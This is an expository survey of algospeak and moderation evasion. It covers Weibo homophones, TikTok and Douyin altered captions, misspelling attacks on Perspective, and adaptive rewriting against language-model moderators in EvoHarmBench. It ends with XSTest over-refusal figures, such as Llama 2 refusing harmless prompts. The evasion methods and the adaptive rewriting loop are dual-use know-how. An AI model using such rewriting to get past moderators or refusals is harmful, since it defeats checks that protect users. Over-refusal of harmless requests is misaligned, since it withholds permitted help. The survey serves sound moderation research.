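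Gerrard attributed the lack of tags largely to moderation, but her data cover only the period after the ban, so they can't show how many of these people had used tags before it. The Instagram accounts also still had some telltale words in their names or profiles. Gerrard found the accounts through those words, so her method would have missed anyone who had dropped them all.

If the signals are in images, a system that uses images should do better than one that uses only text. The 2022 review *Potential benefits and limitations of machine learning* describes two models that predicted which posts a platform would remove. One used text and images from Tumblr and was 89% accurate, while the other used only text from Instagram and was 69% accurate. The models also differed in design, so images may not account for the whole gap.

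Established members of the community had little need to search. Gerrard posted nothing and followed nobody, but once she had browsed and saved posts of this kind, the platforms began recommending more. Pinterest emailed her suggestions almost daily. She concluded that blocking searches mainly protects people who are curious but not yet involved. By that standard, a ban could succeed even if the existing community carried on as before, but neither her study nor Chancellor's measured how many newcomers the ban kept out. Recommendations have since become a target of regulation themselves. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its recommendation algorithm as part of a legal settlement.

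### Platforms with stronger and weaker moderation

In *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) found worse eating-disorder content on a lenient platform than on stricter ones, which is evidence against the idea that moderation generally makes such content worse. They compared Twitter (now X), which did little to restrict the content, with TikTok, which redirected searches for it to mental health resources, and Reddit, which had shut down forums promoting eating disorders in 2018. Their data included 2.6 million tweets, 14,816 TikTok videos and about 396,000 Reddit posts and comments.

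Researchers mapped who retweeted whom on Twitter and used an algorithm to sort the users into groups. Four of the ten largest groups promoted eating disorders. They had few links to groups interested in other subjects, so their members rarely shared anything that challenged their views. Another large group criticized the four. On Reddit, forums about eating disorders had many links to forums about fitness, diet and mental health. Discussion on Reddit and TikTok was more concerned with recovery than discussion on Twitter.

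Stricter moderation did not seem to prevent people from supporting one another. On both Twitter and Reddit, posts about eating disorders expressed more sadness and other negative emotions than posts on most other subjects, and the replies were more positive. Lerman and colleagues concluded that moderation can disrupt harmful communities while leaving this support in place.

TikTok's apparent advantage over Twitter could partly be due to harmful material that the search missed, and Gerrard's results make this a serious weakness in the comparison. The researchers searched both platforms with the same list of terms, but TikTok had blocked some of them, which gave people who posted harmful material a reason to avoid those terms. The study also didn't examine the videos themselves. When TikTok banned another weight-loss tag in 2025, similar content persisted, Michigan Public reported.

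The platforms also attract different users, and users can move between them. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a 2026 review, says that much of the content long considered harmful has migrated to TikTok from Instagram and Facebook. A platform can improve its own figures by driving people elsewhere, which will look like success in a comparison between platforms. Missing search terms affect the Reddit result less, because the researchers sampled whole forums, but it can't show where the members of the closed forums went.

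Lerman and colleagues found that some people evading TikTok's filters were trying to discuss recovery. They misspelled their tags, probably because the ordinary spellings risked attracting moderation. Their videos scored higher for toxic language than videos with mainstream tags, but the researchers warn that automated detectors often misclassify swearing in a personal story as abuse. A misspelling is therefore weak evidence that a post is harmful. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (2020), Feuston, Taylor and Piper spent two years observing and interviewing people with eating disorders to learn how moderation affected them. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that very strict moderation can silence such people and cut them off from support.

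### Public tags and private answers

The best-supported lesson from Instagram is that when a platform blocks particular words, people who still want to communicate switch to words and signals it hasn't blocked. This is weak evidence about whether a language model would refuse a reworded request, because a model, unlike Instagram's filter, can often recognize an altered spelling.

A hashtag also has to be public to be useful. A new spelling helps a community only if other people learn it, and by then moderators and researchers can learn it too. Chancellor and colleagues could count variants because users had published them. Each change also loses some readers, especially newcomers. Someone asking a chatbot for help isn't writing for other users, and outside researchers usually can't see the wording.

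The increase in likes and comments has no obvious counterpart in a private conversation with a language model, since there is no community to respond. But selection probably occurs there too, because many people who get a refusal will give up, and those who keep rewording their request are likely to be more determined on average. A developer who looked only at reworded requests could then find worse intentions than in the original ones, even if the refusals hadn't changed anyone's intentions.

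## Altered spellings on Weibo, Douyin and TikTok

Testing whether a new spelling keeps a post online requires publishing the same message with and without the altered spelling and comparing what happens to each version. Counting new spellings, as researchers did on Instagram, doesn't show this. Three computer scientists at Georgia Tech ran this test on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter that controls political discussion through keyword matching and a large staff of human censors.

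### Homophones on Weibo

Mandarin Chinese has thousands of written characters but only about 400 basic syllables, so most words have homophones, which sound the same but use different characters. Chinese internet users used homophones as a form of protest. For example, they complained about censorship by writing "river crab", which sounds like the word for "harmonize", a slang term for censorship. Once a joke like this becomes popular, censors can add it to the keyword list.

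*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) describes a program that replaces each censored keyword with one of 20 homophones made of common characters, chosen at random each time. Censors who blocked all 20 would also block many innocent posts that contain the same characters.

The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had already censored, published each with its original and altered spellings from 12 new accounts, and checked every minute for 48 hours which were still up.

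| Outcome | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
| Lost in other ways, such as a closed account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Altered posts were slightly more likely to appear, but after two days about as many were gone as in the unaltered group, so the changes mostly delayed their disappearance. Among posts that Weibo removed individually, altered ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and unaltered ones 1.3 hours. A few extra hours can matter a good deal for news of a protest, since people can forward it before it disappears.

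The threefold difference is uncertain because the average for unaltered posts comes from only 31 posts and excludes the 195 that disappeared in other ways. More than half of the unaltered posts also survived, although Weibo had censored all of them before. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors were more lenient because the new accounts had no followers and much of the news was old. Someone with a large audience who wrote about current news would probably have had more posts censored.

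The researchers then paid 22 native speakers to read the altered posts, with three readers per post. The readers knew that homophones had replaced some words. They reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings, and for 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three readers reported none. But they named every original keyword in only 30% of readings, and at least half of the keywords in 60%. People can often follow a post without identifying every word, but they may also say they understood when they only got the gist.

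### What it would cost to catch them all

The program's main effect may have been to increase the censors' workload. In a sample of 11.7 million ordinary posts, the homophones for an average keyword appeared by coincidence in 5,510. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so an average keyword would produce about 47,000 innocent matches daily. A censor who reads 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check them.

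If Weibo automatically blocked every homophone of the study's 422 keywords, it would lose nearly 20 million posts a day, a fifth of the site's daily total. Checking the matches by hand instead would take about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 censors working eight-hour shifts. Padding a spam message makes only that message harder to classify, but using a homophone also makes ordinary messages that contain it look suspicious, which gives the censor false positives.

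This estimate assumes that only a person can tell a disguised keyword from a coincidence. That was reasonable in 2015, but a language model can use the rest of the post to tell them apart, though how well is uncertain. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded language in Chinese online reviews, cites benchmarks from 2025 and earlier in which language models struggled with homophones and often relied on memorized patterns. Newer models are probably better.

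Homophones are one of fourteen evasion methods listed in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a study of Chinese social media users. Others include acronyms, emoji, text turned into pictures, and harmless posts with the real message in the comments. The users it surveyed thought that satire, acronyms and homophones worked best, though this is their opinion and not a measured success rate. Satire requires no altered words, so a filter that could decode every altered spelling would still have to detect that the writer meant the opposite of what they wrote.

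### Permitted subjects on TikTok

Weibo's users were writing about things the censors wanted to remove, but many people who use algospeak on TikTok say they are discussing subjects that the rules allow. In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada, whom they found by searching the app for known examples of algospeak. Most had received at least one notice that they had broken TikTok's rules, for videos they described as harmless.

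A queer creator who used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense had videos repeatedly removed for hate speech. A book reviewer disguised the word "murder" when discussing fictional murders, and a sex educator used emoji to avoid a nudity violation. Another creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote out the word "harassment" and received a violation for it. If these accounts are right, the moderation reacted to a word and ignored how the speaker used it. The creators altered their spelling to get around a filter's mistake, much as someone might rephrase a harmless question after a chatbot wrongly refuses it.

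The interviews give only one side, and people seldom think they deserved a penalty. But there is other evidence of wrongful removals. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) describes an earlier survey of several platforms, in which Black and transgender users reported losing posts that followed the rules. Conservative users also reported many removals, but their posts had typically broken rules on hate speech or misinformation.

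Algospeak also took effort. One creator complained of spending more time dodging the "little community guidelines bot" than making helpful videos. Some creators said their viewers found the altered words funny, but several resented having to use them.

### Guessing at the rules

TikTok publishes its community guidelines but not how it enforces them. Creators in the interviews learned by trial and error and by watching what happened to others. One described uploading a video eleven times before TikTok showed it widely, and credited its altered words. Researchers call beliefs formed this way folk theories, meaning informal explanations of how a system works that its users can't check.

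The hardest beliefs to check are about shadowbanning, in which a platform shows a post to fewer people without telling its author. A video with few views may have been shadowbanned or may just be unpopular. Some of the creators were convinced it had happened to them, but others doubted it, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

Ungless and colleagues surveyed 627 British TikTok users and found that those from marginalized groups often felt censored for posts that didn't break the guidelines. They counted low views as a possible sign of suppression, as TikTok users do, so the survey measures what people experienced and suspected, not what TikTok did. Some suspicions have proved correct, though. In 2019 the German site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos of people with disabilities.

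Altered words also spread for reasons unrelated to moderation. In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) compare the language of TikTok to an avoidance register, a way of speaking that avoids taboo words. They found that creators altered sounds, spellings, meanings and gestures, most often for words about race, gender and sex. Because TikTok users copy one another, the habit had spread to videos at little risk of censorship, where people used it to be funny, to comment on society or to show which side they were on.

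Calhoun tells Yates in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* that some users wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", and TikTok's text-to-speech voice read it aloud as "le dollar bean". Lesbian users liked the mistake and began to use it to describe themselves. By then it had become slang, and would probably have survived even if TikTok had announced that "lesbian" was allowed. *Among the New Words* (2024), a survey of new vocabulary in the journal *American Speech*, notes that people also avoid words on all sorts of subjects "just in case".

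### Altered captions in 200,000 videos

In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) measured how common the practice is, which interviews can't show, using Chinese videos that summarize films. These videos often deal with violence and crime, and they contain a lot of text because their creators narrate the plot and add captions. Zhao collected 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had a larger audience.

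Software read the captions from the video images. A version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 20 examples, then looked for words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters without any linguistic need. The letters usually come from the word's pronunciation, so a Chinese reader can work out what is missing. Zhao checked every entry by hand and kept a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The dictionary leaves out emoji, omitted words and code words, so the amount of algospeak is higher than it shows.

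Altered words appeared on about 80% of the channels but in only 15% of the videos. Even the most sensitive words usually appeared in their normal form. Creators altered 5.5% of words about killing, 4.25% of words about poison and drugs, and 3.5% of words about weapons. Zhao's counts for all topics add up to about 90,000 altered words out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%. A minority of creators did much of the altering, with rates above 10% on 30% of channels.

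Viewers had very little trouble understanding the altered spelling, because it appeared in the captions while the narrator still spoke the original word. It would not have evaded a system that transcribed the audio.

Creators often disguised even the ordinary words "first", "last" and "most" in film summaries. Zhao traces this to China's advertising law, which prohibits absolute claims such as "the best". Regulators have fined many online merchants under the law, and platforms have written it into their own rules. The creators seem to have applied this rule about selling products to plot details, such as the first victim in a thriller.

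Creators can also check their text with Cizhua and Check51, commercial tools that flag risky words before a video goes out. Zhao took a 5% sample of the captions, restored the altered words to their normal spelling, and ran both tools on the text. At least one tool flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, or 36%. Most of the tools' warnings, 947 from Cizhua and 3,116 from Check51, concerned words that creators had left alone. The two tools often differed in the severity they assigned to a word and the reason they gave.

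### Filters that may not exist

Creators and commercial tools disagree so much about which words are dangerous that at least one group must be wrong about many of them. The 110 altered words that the tools didn't flag may still have been dangerous, because only Douyin knows what it filters and the tools' developers are guessing too. The developers may also exaggerate risks to make their tools look useful.

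Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, said that the restrictions on wording apply to e-commerce and not to ordinary users, and dismissed the ban on the word for "money" as a rumor spread by unofficial guides. The company also says that it can recognize sensitive words after people have altered them. If both statements are true, an altered word is either unnecessary or ineffective. But creators have little reason to believe a platform about this, and some have seen colleagues penalized or their own audiences shrink without explanation. Zhao concludes that algospeak depends more on what users believe about moderation than on what platforms moderate.

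Videos with built-in paid advertisements give some evidence about those beliefs. Zhao expected more alteration in them because a creator with a sponsor has more to lose. Overall, alteration was 1.26 percentage points lower after adjusting for caption length and follower count. But compared with other videos from the same channels on the same day, alteration of words like "most" and "first" rose from 2.2% to 3.0%, while alteration of words about drugs and poison fell from 5.4% to 2.6%. Creators may have followed the written rules more closely and relied less on rumors when money was at stake. However, only 498 videos had such advertisements, and Zhao doesn't explain the fall, which may simply reflect sponsors wanting readable captions.

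An altered word can also be meant for a filter on another platform. People who post the same video on several platforms will tend to write captions for the strictest one, so YouTube viewers see spellings meant for Douyin. Counting unnecessary alterations on YouTube would therefore exaggerate how often creators are mistaken about what is filtered.

The dictionary contains almost nothing about the subjects that China censors most severely. Zhao found few disguised references to Xi Jinping, for example, and suggests that the creators avoided such topics because the penalties were too high. Another reason may be that there is little reason to mention him in a film summary. Still, people seem to use algospeak mainly where enforcement is uncertain and the penalty for a mistake is tolerable. People who are sure of the rule and afraid of the punishment may say nothing, and a study of altered words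 will miss them.

Nobody outside the companies can say what share of algospeak targets filters that don't exist. Researchers could find out by posting matched pairs of messages, as in the Weibo experiment, but none of these studies of TikTok and Douyin did so. Until someone does, a list of popular disguises is poor evidence of what a platform blocks. The tricks people share for getting past a chatbot's refusals are probably poor evidence of what it refuses, too. Refusals are at least visible, so a user can tell when a rewording has failed, but a rewording that seems to work may have been unnecessary.

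### Being understood and being detected

A disguise has to fool the filter without also fooling the audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turned this into a formula. As a writer alters more of a message, fewer readers understand it and the detector is less likely to flag it. The writer wants the amount of alteration that gives the highest value of

*Success* = (share of readers who understand) × (1 − chance of detection)

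Suppose that with one altered word, 90% of readers understand a message and the detector catches it 80% of the time. On average, the message then reaches and is understood by 18% of its possible audience (0.9 × 0.2). With three altered words, comprehension falls to 60% and detection to 30%, so that share rises to 42%. With five, detection falls to 5%, but only 15% of readers understand the message, so the share drops to 14%.

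Fillies and colleagues model comprehension as an S-shaped curve:

*Share who understand* = 1 / (1 + e^(*a*(*d* − *b*)))

Here *d* is the amount of alteration, *a* is how steeply comprehension falls, and *b* is the amount of alteration at which comprehension falls to 50%, called the majority understandable modulation. Beyond it, most recipients lose the meaning. This point is higher for people who share slang and background knowledge, because they can understand more heavily altered text. A closed community can therefore use disguises that would make a message unintelligible to the general public.

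To test the idea, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and had GPT-4o identify the six words in each that contributed most to its verdict on whether the sentence was misinformation. A researcher then altered between one and five of those words, starting with the most important, using seven strategies such as misspellings, abbreviations, emoji and code words, which produced 700 altered sentences. Seven language models stood in for the moderator by judging whether each sentence was misinformation, and for the human audience by trying to recover the original words in a separate task.

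Code words escaped detection soonest and were the hardest to recover. The table gives the number of code words at which each model's success rate fell below 50%, estimated from the fitted curves.

| Model | Code words until it failed to recover most originals | Code words until it missed most misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | 3.7 |
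| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The paper also gives 2.7 for GPT-4o-mini's detection, but with either figure, all seven models stopped interpreting the code words correctly before they stopped recognizing the misinformation. By the time a sentence was likely to evade detection, a reader with the model's knowledge would no longer have understood it.

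A model can flag a sentence it can't decode, and this may be because one code word leaves enough of the sentence intact to identify it as misinformation. The models may also have treated strange wording as suspicious in itself. All 700 sentences were misinformation, so the experiment can't show how many harmless but oddly worded sentences the models would have flagged.

Misspelling words did little to prevent detection. With five words misspelled, six of the seven models still caught at least about half of the sentences. GPT-4o-mini caught more than 80% and recovered most of the misspelled words. Other models recovered words erratically, and the curves fitted so badly that two of them put the halfway point at a negative number of words. Fillies and colleagues say detection rates were high because swaps such as "3" for "e" follow conventions that models have seen many times.

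TikTok creators in the 2022 interviews similarly said that invented words worked better than respelled ones until they became popular and TikTok began detecting them. But a wide audience may not know the invented words either. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which publishes in 32 languages, has had videos about drug policy and extremism flagged almost immediately. According to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, its staff disguise words with symbols, numbers and asterisks, and avoid code words because these belong to particular languages and groups. Such spellings are the easiest for both audiences and language models to decipher. That could help a news organization if a moderator that recognizes the word also recognizes that the report is legitimate.

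### How far models can stand in for readers

The experiment probably underestimates human readers. A researcher invented the disguises, so no community had learned them. The scoring was also strict, since a model had to reproduce the original words almost exactly. On Weibo, readers said they could follow 97% of what they read but named all the missing keywords only 30% of the time, so most of those readings would have failed by the stricter measure.

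The detection results also have limits. Replacing the key words of a false claim may leave a sentence that no longer literally makes the claim, so a model that doesn't flag it isn't obviously wrong. The researcher also altered words in a fixed order, regardless of how each model classified the results. In an adaptive test, an evader could have kept the changes that worked.

When the researcher respelled words as other real words, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast stopped flagging most sentences after three or four changes. When asked, all three could still recover most of the original words after five changes, but they apparently did not use this ability when judging the sentences.

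Altered spellings should be much less useful with a chatbot than on TikTok, because the same model interprets the request and determines whether to answer it. But this holds only if the model uses that interpretation in determining whether to answer.

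## Toxicity detectors, from Perspective to language-model moderators

A classifier trained on examples of abuse doesn't need a list of banned words, so it ought to be harder to evade than the filters on Instagram and Weibo. Researchers have often tested this with Perspective, a free tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. Google and Jigsaw had panels of ten people rate millions of comments, then trained a model to predict the ratings. They defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Websites could use the scores to flag comments for a human moderator.

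### Nine altered phrases

According to the University of Washington, Jigsaw put a demonstration of Perspective online on February 23, 2017, and four days later researchers at the university posted *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). They took nine toxic phrases that the site offered as examples, misspelled the offensive words or put punctuation or spaces inside them, and kept trying until the toxicity score fell. The original phrases scored 79% to 91%, and the altered ones scored 2% to 20%. An alteration that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an evader could have built a dictionary of them.

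The researchers also negated the phrases. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. Across the nine phrases, altering the spelling lowered the score by 62 to 84 points, while negating the phrase lowered it by only 6 to 15. Nine hand-picked phrases can't show how often Perspective failed, but on these it behaved much like a keyword filter, missing misspelled insults and flagging negated ones.

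Jigsaw welcomed the study. In a statement published in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), Perspective's project manager, CJ Adams, called the tool "still a very early-stage technology" and agreed that it could only detect patterns similar to the examples it had seen. Users could submit corrections, which Jigsaw would use for training. Hosseini and colleagues had warned that people could also submit false corrections to make the model more lenient.

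### Fixing the spelling problem

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested the same altered phrases on an updated Perspective. The phrases now scored 38% to 94%, so Jigsaw had fixed much of the problem. The researchers then ran the words in each phrase together and added one friendly word. All nine phrases fell to 37% or lower, and Perspective labelled scores under 40% "unlikely to be considered toxic".

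Outsiders couldn't inspect Perspective, but the same test on seven detectors from academic papers suggests why removing spaces worked. Five of the detectors looked up whole words, so they treated a sentence without spaces as a single unknown word and caught almost none of the altered hate speech. The other two used short sequences of characters, most of which remain when the spaces are removed, so they lost accuracy but still worked. Retraining on altered text repaired most of the damage from misspellings and padding, but it barely helped the word-based detectors with missing spaces, because every run-together sentence was a new unknown word.

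Jigsaw later adopted a character-based design itself. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that has no fixed vocabulary and learns which short runs of characters to treat as units. Google's RETVec addressed the same weakness in spam filters. Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in a set of English comments with look-alikes. All the models they tested got worse as the number of replacements rose, but the new one declined least. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, it regained all of its original accuracy. The replacements were chosen at random from a fixed list, not selected for how well they fooled the model.

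In December 2021 Jigsaw began using the new model for ten languages that Perspective had not covered. It initially kept the old models for English and the other existing languages, but planned to move those languages to the new model.

### Missed abuse and false alarms

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests separately whether a detector misses disguised abuse and whether it flags harmless comments, two errors that an overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish. It has 3,728 short English sentences in 29 groups, of which 18 contain different kinds of hate speech and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it. The researchers chose the groups partly by interviewing 21 staff members at organizations that deal with online hate. Several complained that moderation systems penalized people for quoting abuse in order to condemn it. Röttger later led the work on XSTest, which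 applies much the same idea to chatbots.

In December 2020 Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly, but only 48.2% of the harmless ones.

| Type of sentence | Correct verdict | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate with altered spelling (five kinds) | Hateful | 68% to 89% |
| Harmless profanity | Harmless | 98% |
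| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Harmless | 28% |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | Harmless | 16% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | Harmless | 4% |

By then, disguised spelling was no longer Perspective's worst problem. It also handled profanity well, flagging all of the hateful uses and just 2% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 96% of the negated sentences, almost the same rate as for real threats. A single classifier can respond to meaning on one subject and to wording on another, and an average over both would hide the difference. Röttger and colleagues thought more training examples of negation, reclaimed slurs and replies to abuse would probably help.

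The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so Perspective would have made far fewer false alarms on ordinary comments. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, got 86.6% of the harmless sentences right, but only because it passed nearly everything, including 91% of the hate speech.

Later studies suggest that the false alarms persisted. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious failures in several categories after Jigsaw had announced its new model. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a study of negated phrases, reports that Perspective had not improved significantly since the 2017 paper. That claim is plausible for negation, but Gröndahl and colleagues had already shown that it was wrong for the original misspellings.

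### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for retraining Perspective without saying which version was in use. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An evasion rate measured against Perspective therefore applies only to the version tested.

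Developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and researchers used it to grade the models' output. It flagged African-American English and writing by LGBTQ people too often, so filtering with it probably removed a disproportionate amount of both. Grading the models with the same tool would not have revealed the loss.

### Twelve rounds against language-model moderators

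Many platforms now use language models as moderators. The operator gives the model a written rule and a post, and the model decides whether to block the post. The operator can change the rule without training a new classifier, and the model encodes far more knowledge of language than Perspective did.

In *EvoHarmBench* (August 2026), Jian, Cui and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tested how well such moderators cope with someone who keeps revising a blocked post. They started with 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. About a thousand fell into each of five categories: advertising that draws users to other services, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its author had disguised it. The researchers then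 sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises.

The test ran for twelve rounds. In each one, a language model rewrote the posts in a cluster and submitted them to the moderator. It then used the verdicts to revise its approach to the whole cluster, and kept the revision only if the results improved. Another language model compared each rewrite with the original and scored, from 0 to 1, how recognizable the harmful intent still was. The final measure is

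*Miss rate* = (rewrites that pass moderation and score at least 0.5 for recognizable intent) / (all rewrites)

Without the second condition, the rewriting model could succeed by turning every post into nonsense. Fillies and colleagues' formula for algospeak includes a similar penalty for losing readers.

The seven leading models missed 80.3% on average. For comparison, Jian and colleagues gave the same moderators the posts in their original wording, with the same instructions.

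| Moderator | Missed, posts as written | Missed after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

GPT-5.5 was more than five points better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original posts, but the difference disappeared after revision. Most of the increase in misses came in the early rounds. On average, the moderators did best on abuse, missing 62.5%, and worst on pornography, missing 91.7%. Individual models could vary much more between categories. GPT-5.5 missed 46.8% of the abuse and 97.7% of the gambling and fraud.

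Extra safety training did little to help smaller models catch harmful posts. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three such models on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful. The miss rate after twelve rounds fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, barely changed for Qwen3-8B (91.2% to 91.4%), and rose from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Changes within categories were larger and went in both directions. For example, Qwen3-4B's miss rate on pornography fell from 98.6% to 79.0%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's on spam rose from 72.3% to 84.4%.

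The training posts were ordinary moderation data, not rewrites from the test, so training on the rewrites might have helped more. Retraining on padded messages made Lowd and Meek's spam filters effective again, but the experiment did not let the spammer adapt to the retrained filters.

### Why a static test overstates robustness

A static test runs a fixed set of messages through a filter once:

*Static miss rate* = share of messages that pass as written

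An evader who can try again needs only one version to get through:

*Adaptive miss rate* = share of messages for which at least one readable version passes

The original wording counts as one of the versions, so the adaptive rate can't be lower than the static one. Suppose a filter misses 40% of messages, and each new version of a blocked message has an independent 40% chance of passing. With three attempts, 78% of messages get through (1 − 0.6³). In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a filter that catches one version will often catch the next. But an evader who sees the verdicts can also do better than guessing.

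One of Jian and colleagues' clusters, which promoted gambling sites, had an extreme gap. The moderators caught every post as written, so a static test made from that cluster would have given them a perfect score. After twelve rounds, they missed 85.7%.

The nine Perspective phrases are a smaller example. Hosseini and colleagues chose their alterations by watching the 2017 version's scores. A year later the same alterations were a static test, and the updated Perspective did fairly well on it until Gröndahl and colleagues tried something new. Static tests also become easier with age, because developers can train on the published examples or similar ones. Röttger and colleagues warned that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, and that a fixed test can't keep up with changes in language.

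Static tests are still useful for comparing false alarms, which EvoHarmBench doesn't measure. It contains no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### How far to trust the 80% figure

The starting posts had all escaped a platform's moderation, and a language model had screened them for signs of disguise, so even the 38.4% is probably well above the share of all harmful posts that these models would miss. But the choice of posts can't by itself explain the increase to 80.3%, since both figures come from the same set.

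The moderators' instructions may have contributed to the increase. For advertising, the model was supposed to pass a post if the evidence was insufficient, so a rewrite only had to create doubt. The moderators also gave reasons for their verdicts, which helped guide the next revision, while someone whose post disappears from a real platform often learns much less. On the other hand, the test used one approach for a whole cluster, and a person working on a single post might find a better one.

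The readability judge was unreliable. People checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and found 83.8% of those the judge had counted as still harmful to be harmful, but also 77% of those it had rejected, so its verdicts carried little information. Jian and colleagues call their miss rate a conservative lower bound because the judge rejected so many rewrites that people recognized as harmful. A stricter lower bound would also remove the rewrites it wrongly accepted. If the 83.8% agreement holds for the whole test, that would reduce the miss rate from 80.3% to about 67%, still far above 38.4%.

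The data are also entirely in Chinese. Evasive rewriting is especially varied on Chinese platforms, as the homophones on Weibo suggest, so the rates could be lower in other languages.

The results depended even more on which model did the rewriting. The main test used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the researchers chose partly because it was less cautious than the leading models. When Qwen3-32B replaced it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9%, only slightly above its 37.1% rate with no rewriting. Qwen3-32B also took over judging readability, so the drop may reflect stricter judging as well as weaker rewriting. Either way, the 80.3% figure is specific to these moderators facing one capable rewriting model.

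Some of what the rewriting model learned was specific to the moderator it was adapting to. Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave them unchanged to the other two. Those moderators missed 49% to 55% of the rewrites, which is 14 to 21 percentage points more than they missed of the original posts, but well below the 73% they missed when the rewriting model could adapt to them.

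GPT-5.5 made a poor rewriter because it refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless versions in 79% of cases. Gemini's miss rate was only 12%. Yet as a moderator, GPT-5.5 had missed 73% of the rewrites aimed at it. The 79% and 73% figures measure different things, but the contrast makes sense because the purpose is fairly clear in a request to rewrite a harmful post for evasion and hidden in the finished rewrite.

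## Experiments that change the words of a request and count refusals

Researchers studying whether refusals follow a request's words or its meaning began with harmless requests, because early chatbots refused so many of them.

### Over-refusal in 2023 and 2024

The 250 harmless prompts in XSTest cover ten ways an innocent question can resemble a dangerous one. Some contain a word with two senses, such as "coke", and others use a figure of speech, ask for the definition of a crime or mention violence in a video game. Röttger and colleagues gave the prompts to three models in 2023 and read every reply themselves. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with answering. Llama 2, for example, said that it could not suggest harmful activities and then listed ways to kill time at an airport.

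| Model | Harmless prompts refused outright | Harmless prompts partly refused | Harmful prompts refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original safety instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without them | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

After this and other criticism, Meta removed Llama 2's original instructions. Most of GPT-4's refusals were about private details of fictional characters.

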